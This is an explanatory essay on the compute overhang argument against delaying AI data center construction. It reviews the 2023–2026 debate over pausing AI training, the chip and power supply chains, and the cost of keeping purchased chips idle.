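# The compute overhang objection to delaying data center construction

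## What a compute overhang is and how a construction delay could cause one

The compute overhang objection is an argument against slowing artificial intelligence (AI) by delaying the construction of data centers. An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized chips, with the cooling and electricity the chips need. Some people who fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone can control it want governments to delay new data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes a US bill with that aim.

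People who raise this objection accept that a construction delay would slow AI for a while. Without new data centers, the strongest AI systems improve more slowly, but chip factories keep running and researchers keep finding better methods. When the data centers open, developers may get much more capable systems within a short time, instead of through steady improvement, and have little idea how to handle them.

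### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing capacity available for AI work. It requires chips, buildings to hold them and electricity to run them, and a company that lacks any one of these can't use the other two for AI work.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a program adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts its data well or succeeds at the tasks it practises on. Inference is running the finished model to serve users. A model with more parameters can learn more patterns but needs more data to do so, so training compute grows faster than model size. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) gave the rule of thumb that a model three times as large takes nine times as much compute to train but only three times as much to run. Developers therefore need very large clusters of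 chips for training, and a cluster that has trained a model can then run a great many copies of it.

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compute for training the leading models is growing about fivefold a year. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is to have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the company's leading model of 2023. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, attributes capability gains to better algorithms and larger, cleaner datasets as well as compute. Developers have also made substantial gains recently by using more compute at inference, letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which doesn't require a new training run.

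### From the chip factory to a working cluster

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes three inputs to an AI chip: logic wafers, from which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processor; stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed the processor data; and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory on a single base. A shortage of any one delays the finished chip. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, packaging was the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. In economic terms, it was the binding constraint, meaning that more wafers or memory would not have increased chip output.

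Manufacturers then mount the chips in racks. One standard rack from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, holds 72 of them in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so AI data centers pipe liquid through metal plates on the chips. An owner with surplus racks therefore cannot install them in an older data center without upgrading its power and cooling.

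Developers next put up the building and arrange its power. They connect to the public grid, build gas plants on the site, or do both; Abilene starts on its own gas turbines and adds a grid connection later. The choice of power source greatly affects the cost. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives a typical price of $9–11 billion per gigawatt for a "powered shell", a data center building without its chips, while the head of Crusoe, the company building Abilene, put his own sites at $19.2 billion with the gas plants included.

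In the last step, commissioning, workers fit out the halls, install the racks, wire the network and switch the machines on. In its data on build times, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, or longer if cooling or power is not yet in place. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years.

A construction delay stops the last part of this chain: the building, the power supply and the commissioning, which requires both. It does not stop wafer and memory production, packaging or rack assembly, and much of that work happens in Taiwan and South Korea, where a US law on buildings does not directly apply. The steps that can continue also account for most of the cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data center typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server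 power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else.

Chips that have been sold but cannot run for lack of a building or power form an idle stock. How quickly their owner could use them depends on what is holding them up. If only the grid connection is late, the chips may already be installed in a finished data center and can start running soon after the power arrives. If a law has banned construction, the owner still has to build the data center after the law is repealed.

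### An older meaning and a newer one

"Overhang" originally referred to software arriving late, not to construction delays. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote of a "computing overhang" in this sense in a 2012 paper, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) explain the idea in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. Suppose computing power keeps doubling every couple of years while the algorithms for human-like intelligence prove extremely hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, the world is full of cheap computers. The new AI can spread across those machines until its copies outnumber people, and each copy might think thousands or millions of times faster than a person.

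The same year Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave this "hardware overhang" a place in a larger theory of how fast machine intelligence might improve. Bostrom wrote the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, because the quickest way to get more out of a working AI is to run more of it. How much this helps depends on how much computing power the first system needs. In Bostrom's example, a program that runs on one personal computer could be scaled up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, while one that already fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up. Bostrom also considered an "algorithm overhang", a supply of improved methods worked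 out in advance, but thought it less likely.

The older meaning led to two different policies. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a later chapter of the book, notes that more hardware progress meant a larger overhang and a faster takeoff. Slower hardware growth therefore looked helpful in this respect. Others concluded that AI developers should hurry. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025) rejects this idea as suicidal, but explains the reasoning behind it. If the smartest AIs always needed nearly all of the world's computers, no single discovery could release thousands of such AIs at once.

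The newer meaning took hold in 2023, when people began to argue about a deliberate pause in AI development. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates it with a thought experiment in which a worldwide ban stops all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then ends completely. Because hardware has improved in the meantime, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before, and capabilities grow rapidly until they return to the old trend. This rapid growth is called catch-up growth. Unlike the older kind of overhang, which nobody chose and which lasts until a discovery is made, this one results from government policy.

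People still use the word in both ways, and in others. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that friends of its author gave different answers when asked what the term meant, and suggests that writers either avoid it or define it each time. The post favors saying that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A slightly wider definition suits data centers better: a compute overhang is computing capacity that is not yet used to advance AI but could quickly be brought in to do so later.

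Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* proposes measuring an overhang in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million. If developers had to stay at Grok 4's scale for those two years while the supply of usable chips grew at that rate, the resulting overhang would be a factor of 25, or 1.4 orders of magnitude.

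### Training pauses and construction freezes

Most writing on overhang is about a training pause, which halts the development of stronger models but leaves chips installed and running for other uses. During the pause, a company keeps serving its existing models to paying customers. It has reason to buy more chips as it gains customers, and chip designers have reason to improve them. One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* imagined a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three new generations, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing. When the pause ends, the machines are already installed and powered, so the company only has to switch them from inference to training.

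A construction freeze halts the building or powering of new data centers but lets AI research continue on existing machines. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* calls this indirect way of slowing AI a "double-bank shot" because the law regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to hold back capabilities.

The resulting overhang is different in nearly every way. Chips that are already installed can keep training stronger models, so frontier models keep improving, though with less new compute than they would have had. New chips have nowhere to run, so they earn nothing, but someone still has to pay for them. When the freeze ends, their owner needs data halls, cooling and electricity before using any of them.

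A construction freeze might create a larger overhang in one respect than a strict pause on all AI research. Researchers who can't get more machines have a strong incentive to get more out of the ones they have, and investors may fund that work, or build power plants for when construction resumes. Some of the new methods may reach their full effect only on larger clusters. These accumulated methods would be a software overhang, adding to any overhang from idle chips.

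### Five premises

The objection to a construction freeze needs five things to be true.

1. **Chip output continues.** Factories go on making AI chips during the delay at something like the rate they would have kept without it. For that, customers have to keep ordering chips that they cannot yet switch on, or expect to switch on soon enough to justify the order.

2. **The chips are kept and stay useful.** Owners hold on to them, in a place where they can later serve AI development, and do not sell them for other work. When power becomes available, the stored chips must still be worth running beside newer ones that do more with the same electricity.

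3. **The restriction ends quickly enough to release them together.** Stein-Perlman lists several ways in which a limit on AI could vanish suddenly: it expires on a fixed date, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it in alarm at a foreign rival. For a construction freeze the physical release has to be quick as well as the legal one.

4. **Capability responds quickly to the added compute.** Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer who has fallen behind jumps back up to it as soon as the limit goes. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and the lost time stays lost. *Cruxes for overhang* places the truth somewhere between them, and asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had spent the same compute in 2018.

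5. **A faster rise is more dangerous than the same rise without the delay.** The comparison is between, say, two years of progress spread over two years and two years of standstill followed by the whole advance at once. In the second case safety researchers have less time with each new generation of models, and the public has less time to get used to one before the next appears. But the advance also comes later, and the objection has to hold that the lost warning outweighs the added time.

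All five can hold in part, and partial failures compound. Suppose that without a freeze a developer's compute would have grown fivefold, and that under the freeze it stays at its starting level, K. The freeze has then kept out 4K of new compute. Let *a* be the share of the missing chips that factories still make, *b* the share of those that owners keep in useful condition, and *c* the share of those that start up together at the end. Compute then jumps by a factor of

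1 + 4*abc*

If all three shares are 1, the factor is 5 and the developer catches up completely. If each share is 0.7, the factor is about 2.4, equal to roughly six months of growth at the old rate of fivefold a year. Software gains made during the freeze would add to the jump. How dangerous the jump would be is a separate question that depends on how developers and governments had used the time before it.

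## The dispute over pausing AI training, 2023 to 2026

People who object to construction delays take much of their reasoning from an earlier dispute about pausing AI training. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited compute overhang as a reason to want advanced AI sooner. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Overhang soon became one of the main arguments against a pause.

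### Altman's case for short timelines

Altman's essay, "Planning for AGI and beyond", is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He separated two unknowns: how soon AGI will arrive, and how quickly more powerful successors will follow it, which AI researchers call the speed of takeoff. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion of the essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

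1. Computing power becomes cheaper and more plentiful every year, whether or not anyone has built AGI.
2. The later AGI arrives, the more spare computing power its developers can bring in to run and improve it.
3. More spare computing power makes takeoff faster.
4. A slow takeoff is safer, because developers can learn from working systems how to control them, and everyone else has time to adapt.
5. Other things being equal, then, an early AGI is safer than a late one.

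One LessWrong reader thought the second step was backwards. If AGI came very soon, companies would still have plenty of room to increase their spending on compute, so the overhang would be large. Another reader suggested that Altman had a halt in mind. If work on AGI stopped for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader found this sensible but complained that it conflated two situations, one in which researchers work for ten years and then succeed, and another in which they stop for ten years and then succeed almost at once. Altman's sentence doesn't distinguish the two, but a pause resembles the second.

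In the same essay, he also wrote that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute for new models, and that slowing down at critical junctures would probably be important.

### Belrose's case against a pause

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose applied similar reasoning to a government moratorium. Engineers rarely make a complicated system safe at the first attempt, so they watch what it does, correct it and watch again. Belrose argued that this works for AI as long as each model is only modestly more capable than the last, and that researchers can then use models they have already tested to help with the new one. After a sudden leap in capability, the new model may be too clever for anyone to correct. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers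 did not intend) to such leaps.

Belrose thought such leaps unlikely by default, because returns to training compute diminish fairly sharply. A pause could produce one anyway. Governments would find it hard to stop hardware research, since graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models, have many other uses in consumer electronics and science. Between 2006 and 2021, the GPU computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a ten-year pause, it would double four times, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power. After twenty years it would buy 256 times as much. Developers could use the whole improvement at once when the pause ended.

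Belrose did not think that lifting the pause gradually would fully solve the problem. The hardware that developers could legally use would still have to improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubted that politicians would keep to a careful schedule while countries outside the pause were catching up.

Belrose's second complaint was that a pause would hurt safety research, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose compared this with the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose models to study and, in Belrose's judgment, produced theories that did very little to help with later systems.

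Belrose's doubling time of 2.5 years implies a large overhang only after a long pause. Over two years, it gives a factor of 2^(2/2.5), or about 1.7. Training compute for leading models would grow 25-fold in the same period at its recent pace, but most of that growth comes from companies buying more chips rather than from chips becoming cheaper. The overhang after a two-year pause would therefore be small unless companies kept buying more chips during the pause.

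### Would companies keep buying chips?

The LessWrong writer RobertM doubted the overhang objection. In *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in 2023 and published the next year, RobertM first argued that a pause does net harm only if safety researchers know less when AI reaches a given level than they would have known at that level without the pause. Some catch-up growth after a pause is not enough to show this.

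RobertM illustrated this with a scale of capability. AI might gain one point in each of ten periods, or stay at zero for nine periods and gain all ten points in the last. Anyone who considers the jump worse is assuming that AI becomes dangerous at ten points and not at two or seven, and that lessons from weaker models apply to dangerous ones. They are also assuming that developers would gain all ten points at the end, which RobertM thought unlikely.

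Progress in AI requires hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, including tools for large training runs and teams that know how to use them. RobertM expected a pause to reduce investment in all of these, with chipmakers expanding more slowly and fewer people entering the field. Many of the missed steps also have to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up all at once when the pause ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* similarly argues that AI progress brings in revenue, investment, skilled staff and useful data, all of which speed up further progress, and that a pause interrupts this.

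How quickly developers could use up an overhang matters too. Suppose that, without a pause, they would take about two years to get from the first very powerful models to superintelligence. RobertM reasoned that researchers would lose much of their time with those models only if developers used up the overhang within months, or a year at most. If using it up also took two years, researchers would have just as much time with the models, plus the pause itself.

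RobertM conceded that a sharp spike after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back a single input while everything else continued at the same speed, though this would depend on the input. This matters for construction freezes because a training pause discourages investment in all inputs, while a construction freeze directly holds back only buildings and power. A freeze affects other inputs to the extent that investors and chipmakers react to it.

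Several commenters disputed the claim about demand. They argued that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs, and that companies would still need more chips for inference. They also pointed out that Nvidia had grown by selling graphics cards for video games. One commenter thought such a limited pause would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place.

The commenter who had imagined a 64-fold improvement from three new generations of Nvidia chips in three years added that algorithms might also improve 64-fold, for a combined factor of 4,096. If the amount companies would spend on one training run also doubled each year, the combined factor after three years would be about 32,000.

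This is far too high as a forecast. At Belrose's doubling time, three years of hardware progress gives a factor of 2.3. The commenter reached 64 by assuming a fourfold improvement every year, based on a comparison of two gaming cards that Nvidia released about two years apart. The last step also assumes that spending would rise, although RobertM expected a pause to discourage that.

The two sides disagreed about what the chip shortage of 2023 showed. RobertM took it as a sign that chipmakers expand cautiously in a boom and would be even more cautious if their largest customers cut back. The commenter replied that factories take time to build and that a company with a near-monopoly restricts supply to raise its profits. Both accounts fit the shortage, so it does little to settle the dispute. The commenters did have a good point about revenue. If a company's customers pay for its chips, a pause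 in training removes only the orders it would have placed for training, and its other orders can continue for as long as the customers keep paying.

### The search for precedents

If catch-up growth usually follows a pause, it should appear in other technologies that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while one of their main inputs kept improving. In 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for such a technology. Heninger excluded technologies that had stalled because of their own technical difficulties, since these are a poor guide to the effects of policy.

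He looked at several hundred graphs of performance, cost and output from the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, and from 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological records. He also considered products that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The land speed record came closest to showing an overhang. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it rose little from then until 1963. The Second World War diverted industry to other purposes but also led engineers to develop jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but still did not quite reach the prewar trend. Another long pause followed. Heninger noted that few people had put serious money into the record. If it had mattered more, someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car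 earlier.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern better, with a pause and then a leap back to the trend, but the pause was technical, because engineers needed to make three changes at once to get from the third generation of cables to the fourth. US Prohibition, by contrast, was an actual ban, lasting from 1920 to 1933. During those years, industry in general improved and other countries went on making alcohol. Heninger could not find comparable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

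He also considered what people expect of nuclear power. Its US advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If they believed in overhang, they would extend the falling costs of the 1960s to the present and predict a reduction by a factor of about a million, but nobody predicts that.

Heninger summarized the findings of his AI Impacts study as "No". Some LessWrong readers thought this too categorical, given the land speed record, and one proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a better example of an overhang. The treaty restricted warships between the world wars while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers at an enormous rate. When Heninger checked, the available figures for naval tonnage suggested an overhang for the US navy and perhaps the Italian one, but for no other great power,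 and some of the figures seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. A naval writer he consulted added that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

A reader of AI Impacts raised a more serious objection. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so no overhang builds up when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper whatever happens to frontier models. Heninger's study contains a partial answer. Racing cars accounted for practically none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers did not care whether anyone was chasing the record. AI companies, however, are among the main buyers of GPUs and the only market for Google's TPU chips. If they stopped buying, chip progress would probably slow.

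The several hundred graphs make the evidence look stronger than it is. Very few show an interruption from outside, and even fewer show a ban followed by complete repeal, so the test depends on a handful of cases. Those cases can't rule out catch-up growth in AI, but they make it hard to treat such growth as the normal result of a pause.

Heninger argued that clean repeals are rare because the coalition that won a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has less money than before. When a ban does end, some restrictions tend to survive. For example, American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under strict guidelines after the Asilomar conference the following year. A ban also discourages investors and students while it lasts. Heninger expected money to come back fairly quickly afterwards,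 and skilled people more slowly.

### Altman's chip plans

In early 2024 Altman was trying to raise money to expand the world's chip production, with as much as $7 trillion under discussion. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, contrasted this with the previous year's essay, arguing that someone who believes an early AGI is safer because there is less spare compute should not be trying to multiply the supply. Some LessWrong readers suspected that Altman had wanted to move fast anyway and had found the overhang argument afterwards.

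The best defense of Altman distinguishes the total number of chips from the number that are idle. A large idle stock is dangerous because someone can suddenly put it to use. If developers use every chip as soon as it is made, models improve in smaller steps and faults show up along the way. One defender added that if weaker AI were already in wide use, the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

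A critic replied that speeding things up can't always make takeoff slower. If the next century's technical progress happened overnight, the result would be extremely powerful AI and the fastest takeoff imaginable. Anyone who hopes for a gradual takeoff has to explain what will keep it gradual, and for many people the explanation was the limited supply of chips. In a simple model from *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, more investment can also greatly increase the maximum speed of takeoff if AGI is near.

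The defense works for the newer kind of overhang, which a policy creates by holding compute back. It does not support what Altman wrote in 2023, which was about when AGI arrives. Overhang in that older sense includes chips in use as well as idle ones, so more factories would make it worse. Altman could consistently have said that steady, fully used growth in compute is safer than growth that a government holds back and then releases, but that weaker claim gives no reason to hurry.

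Lovely later commented on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that later events had supported the charge, since OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Those deals also support RobertM's argument about demand, because chipmakers could not ignore losing a customer of that size.

### Carlsmith on restraint

By 2026 people who wanted the option of slowing AI were treating overhang as one risk among many. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote an essay that year on "capability restraint", his term for deliberately limiting how capable AI becomes and how fast. He lists overhangs among its possible harms, because accumulated progress might hurt a civilization that had not adapted to it. Belrose had worried mainly that researchers would lose the chance to correct their models, but the harm Carlsmith describes could occur even if they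 had done that work well. He still favors serious efforts to make restraint possible, and worries less about overhang than about restraint concentrating power or giving authoritarian states an advantage.

He also argues for setting safety conditions at each new level of capability, which developers would have to meet before moving up, rather than thinking of restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes as before. Restraint would then not have to end all at once. Some treaty proposals also try to avoid such a sudden end.

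Carlsmith's discussion of algorithms matters more for the size of an overhang. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue group with a tenth as much compute as a paused leader would need just over three halvings, or a little more than two years, to catch up. He therefore thinks international restraint could work for a few years but doubts it could last for decades. Algorithmic progress might slow if researchers had less compute for experiments, or speed up if AI did more of the research.

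The same estimate implies that if algorithmic research continued at its old pace during a two-year training pause, developers would get eight times as much out of each chip afterward. The cheaper hardware in Belrose's argument gives a factor of 1.7 over the same period. Algorithmic progress could easily matter more than hardware progress in a short pause.

### What changes when buildings are the constraint

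The argument that chip demand would barely fall assumes that buyers can run the chips and earn money from them. In a construction freeze, they couldn't do that with additional chips once the existing data centers were full. A company might still replace old chips with new ones that do more with the same electricity. This would keep some orders coming, but the new chips would be used immediately, not stockpiled. Belrose's argument from improving hardware is also weaker in a freeze, because chip sales pay for much of the research behind new chips.

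The complaint about safety research hardly applies to a construction freeze, because researchers would still get new models to study, though less often. Most algorithmic improvements would not pile up unused either, because developers would use them as they found them. By the end of a two-year construction freeze, developers would already be using much of the eightfold gain that would build up during a two-year training pause.

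Some replies to the objection are also weaker when applied to a construction freeze. Heninger expected a ban to convince investors and students that AI was no longer the next big thing. A freeze would discourage them less, because companies would still be releasing better models, perhaps with more customers than they could serve. Money and skilled people might well stay in the field, ready to expand. This is close to the situation in RobertM's concession, where one input is missing and the rest continue.

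RobertM's point about sequential steps becomes stronger, since data centers have to be built and commissioned before any training can happen in them. Developers also have to learn to use what they have installed. As AI Impacts notes in *Cruxes for overhang*, a very large training run should go better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier.

*Cruxes for overhang* also exempts policies that only raise the cost of compute, and some construction delays do little else. A developer who can't get a grid connection may pay extra for gas turbines and open on time. One who can't build in the United States may build abroad, as Belrose expected companies to do with training during a pause. In both cases the chips are soon running, so there is little overhang but also little delay.

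The dispute about demand also applies to a construction freeze, where the case for buying chips is weaker. Under a training pause, a company has to judge whether its customers will need more chips, but under a construction freeze it would be paying for chips it knows it cannot switch on yet. It may still buy them to keep its place in the queue if it expects the freeze to end in six months, but it has little reason to if it expects five years, because the chips would be old before they ran.

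## Microsoft's chips without power and the cost of keeping chips idle

The best-known case of chips lacking power is Microsoft's. At the end of October 2025, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared with Sam Altman on the technology podcast BG2. The host, Brad Gerstner, said that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saw almost no chance of a compute glut in the next two to three years, and asked whether they agreed.

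In BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, Nadella said that supply and demand were hard to predict, but that Microsoft's biggest problem was getting power and finishing buildings near it quickly enough. Without those, he said, a company may have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". This was his problem at the time, because he had enough chips but not enough "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for racks. He was short of finished buildings as much as of power, although Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* emphasized electricity.

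He did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long, so he could have meant a few weeks of deliveries or far more. His remark shows that a buyer can accumulate idle chips even where no law restricts construction, but it does not show how large that stock can get.

### How Microsoft paced its buying

Within days, Nadella gave a fuller account of Microsoft's plans in Dwarkesh Patel's *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. One of the interviewers was Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers. He pointed out that in the second half of 2024 Microsoft had given up sites it was going to lease and stopped work on others. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took some of these sites. SemiAnalysis had lowered its forecast of Microsoft's capacity by 2028 from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

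Nadella said he made the change partly because he did not want Microsoft to depend on one large customer and wanted data centers in more countries. He also did not want to own too many chips of a single generation, because Nvidia had started releasing new generations faster and Microsoft could be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". The racks for Vera Rubin, the generation due in 2026, and for its successor would need much more power and very different cooling, so he did not want to build many gigawatts of data centers designed for the current racks.

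Microsoft therefore planned to add some chips from each generation every year. It was also starting more buildings, leasing others, and renting GPUs that smaller cloud companies had already installed. Renting avoids unplugged chips because the cloud company has to find the building and power. Nadella said the time from receiving equipment to handing it over for real work was about 90 days at Microsoft's own site in Atlanta.

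None of this was simply a reaction to the chips in storage. Microsoft gave up the sites about a year before Nadella complained of a shortage of buildings, and may have contributed to the shortage by doing so. But his reasons for pacing purchases would apply even more strongly to a company that could not open any new buildings.

### Chip stocks in 2026

If many buyers had been in Microsoft's position, unsold chips might have begun to pile up at Nvidia, but its inventory grew only as fast as its sales. Inventory rose from $19.8 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, to $21.4 billion in January 2026, according to OpenCapital. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that it had reached $31.6 billion by late July. In both October 2025 and July 2026, Nvidia held about 1.3 quarters' worth of sales, measured at cost. The company attributed the latest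 increase to preparations for Vera Rubin.

However, Nvidia's inventory doesn't include chips that customers have already bought, and a stock like Microsoft's would consist of those. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) argues that the hardware is now with the buyers, somewhere "between a loading dock and a running cluster". TSMC holds only about two and a half days' worth of finished goods. Customers' unpaid bills to Nvidia rose from $38.5 billion in January to $63.1 billion in July, and the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60 in one quarter. This could mean that customers aren't ready to use what they have bought, but Nvidia says the reason is that it gave some large customers longer to pay.

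Oracle's figures suggest that it does not have a large stock of idle chips. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle's chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, saying that the company delivered 850 megawatts of AI capacity, with more than 300,000 GPUs, in about one quarter of 2026. Customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs. That percentage probably leaves out chips still in boxes, but Oracle is not short of places to put chips if it can install 300,000 GPUs in a quarter.

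The public figures therefore give no clear sign that stocks of idle chips grew in 2026, but a moderate increase spread across many buyers' warehouses would not show up in them.

### The dispute over late data centers

In August 2026 Nvidia called securing "land, power and shell" (the shell is the building itself) the next critical phase of the buildout. It has begun to guarantee some customers' leases and would have to pay if they defaulted. The largest guarantees, capped at $105 billion, cover a site in Ohio where OpenAI is to lease about 4.25 gigawatts of data centers filled with Nvidia hardware.

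Reports in the spring of 2026 suggested a severe shortage of data center buildings. On April 1, Bloomberg published an estimate from the research firm Sightline Climate that the United States was due to add about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity that year but had only about 5 under construction. Other outlets soon wrote that half of the data centers due that year faced delay or cancellation.

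Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dispute this claim for SemiAnalysis in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They calculate from satellite images that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. They also argue that the count took developers' announcements at face value. Many of the supposedly late projects had no financing, grid connection or equipment on order, and were never likely to open in 2026. In Texas, for example, the grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts of new connections, nearly five times the state's record demand.

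Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent from developers. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so it has an interest in showing that rival counts are wrong. The forecast allowed for delays from the start, so its stability means that data centers were opening about as late as SemiAnalysis had expected.

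Knuhtsen and colleagues describe several delays. In New Jersey, a developer building for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 but had about 25 running in mid-December, because equipment arrived late and fitting-out was slow. At Denton, Texas, bad weather, permits and a redesign of Nvidia's GB200 systems held up a site for CoreWeave, another cloud company. An Oracle campus in New Mexico may not have power until 2029, since it depends on a gas pipeline that has run into trouble with regulators.

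These cases matter more to the stock of idle chips than the canceled announcements do. A developer with no financing has probably not ordered any chips, so canceling its project leaves none idle. At a nearly finished site, the tenant may already have taken delivery of its chips, and a delay could leave them idle. The delays in New Jersey and Texas lasted months rather than years. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN describes a similar case from November 2026, when the cloud company IREN postponed capacity for Microsoft from the end of the year to January or February because Microsoft had asked for changes to the network.

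SemiAnalysis may well be right about the count without contradicting Nadella, because he was comparing the supply of buildings with the supply of chips, not with a construction schedule. If chip deliveries double in a year while data center capacity grows by half, chips will pile up even if every building opens on time.

### A billion dollars of idle chips

Nvidia's estimates for the Ohio site imply that a billion dollars buys roughly 7,500 to 10,000 GPUs from an upcoming generation, which would need between 20 and 30 megawatts.

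Accountants spread the cost of such equipment over its expected life. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave's lenders assume that the equipment lasts six years, losing the same amount of value each year until it is worth nothing. Other companies make similar assumptions, though Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that these estimates are too long for chips with a product cycle of two or three years, and that they make cloud companies look more profitable than they are.

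A billion dollars of chips with a six-year life loses $167 million of value a year. Assuming, for round numbers, that the owner also pays 10% a year in financing, the first year in storage costs $267 million. With a three-year life, that rises to $433 million.

The right lifetime to assume for a stored chip depends on why chips lose value. A stored chip keeps most of its value if chips mainly wear out from use, but if they mainly become obsolete, it loses value as fast as a running chip and earns no revenue to offset the loss. Nadella was worried about obsolescence. Nvidia was selling Blackwell chips when he spoke. A year later, Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

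The table compares a billion dollars of stored chips with new ones. The first rate of improvement is Belrose's, a doubling every 2.5 years. The second is the rate if the computing power a dollar buys doubled with each annual generation, which would be faster than the historical rate.

| Time in storage | Value left on a six-year life | Computing compared with $1 billion of new chips, doubling every 2.5 years | The same, doubling every year | Interest at 10% a year |
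|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92% | 87% | 71% | $49 million |
| 1 year | 83% | 76% | 50% | $100 million |
| 2 years | 67% | 57% | 25% | $210 million |
| 3 years | 50% | 44% | 13% | $331 million |

Suppose a company knows it won't have power for two years. If it buys chips now, it will have spent $1.21 billion, including interest, by the time it switches them on. If it waits, it can buy the same amount of computing for about $570 million at the slower rate of improvement, or $250 million at the faster one, so buying early costs between two and five times as much.

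Storing chips also has smaller costs. A warranty that runs from the date of delivery expires while the chips are in storage. A company that stored three generations of racks might need three kinds of hall, or have to adapt new halls to old equipment.

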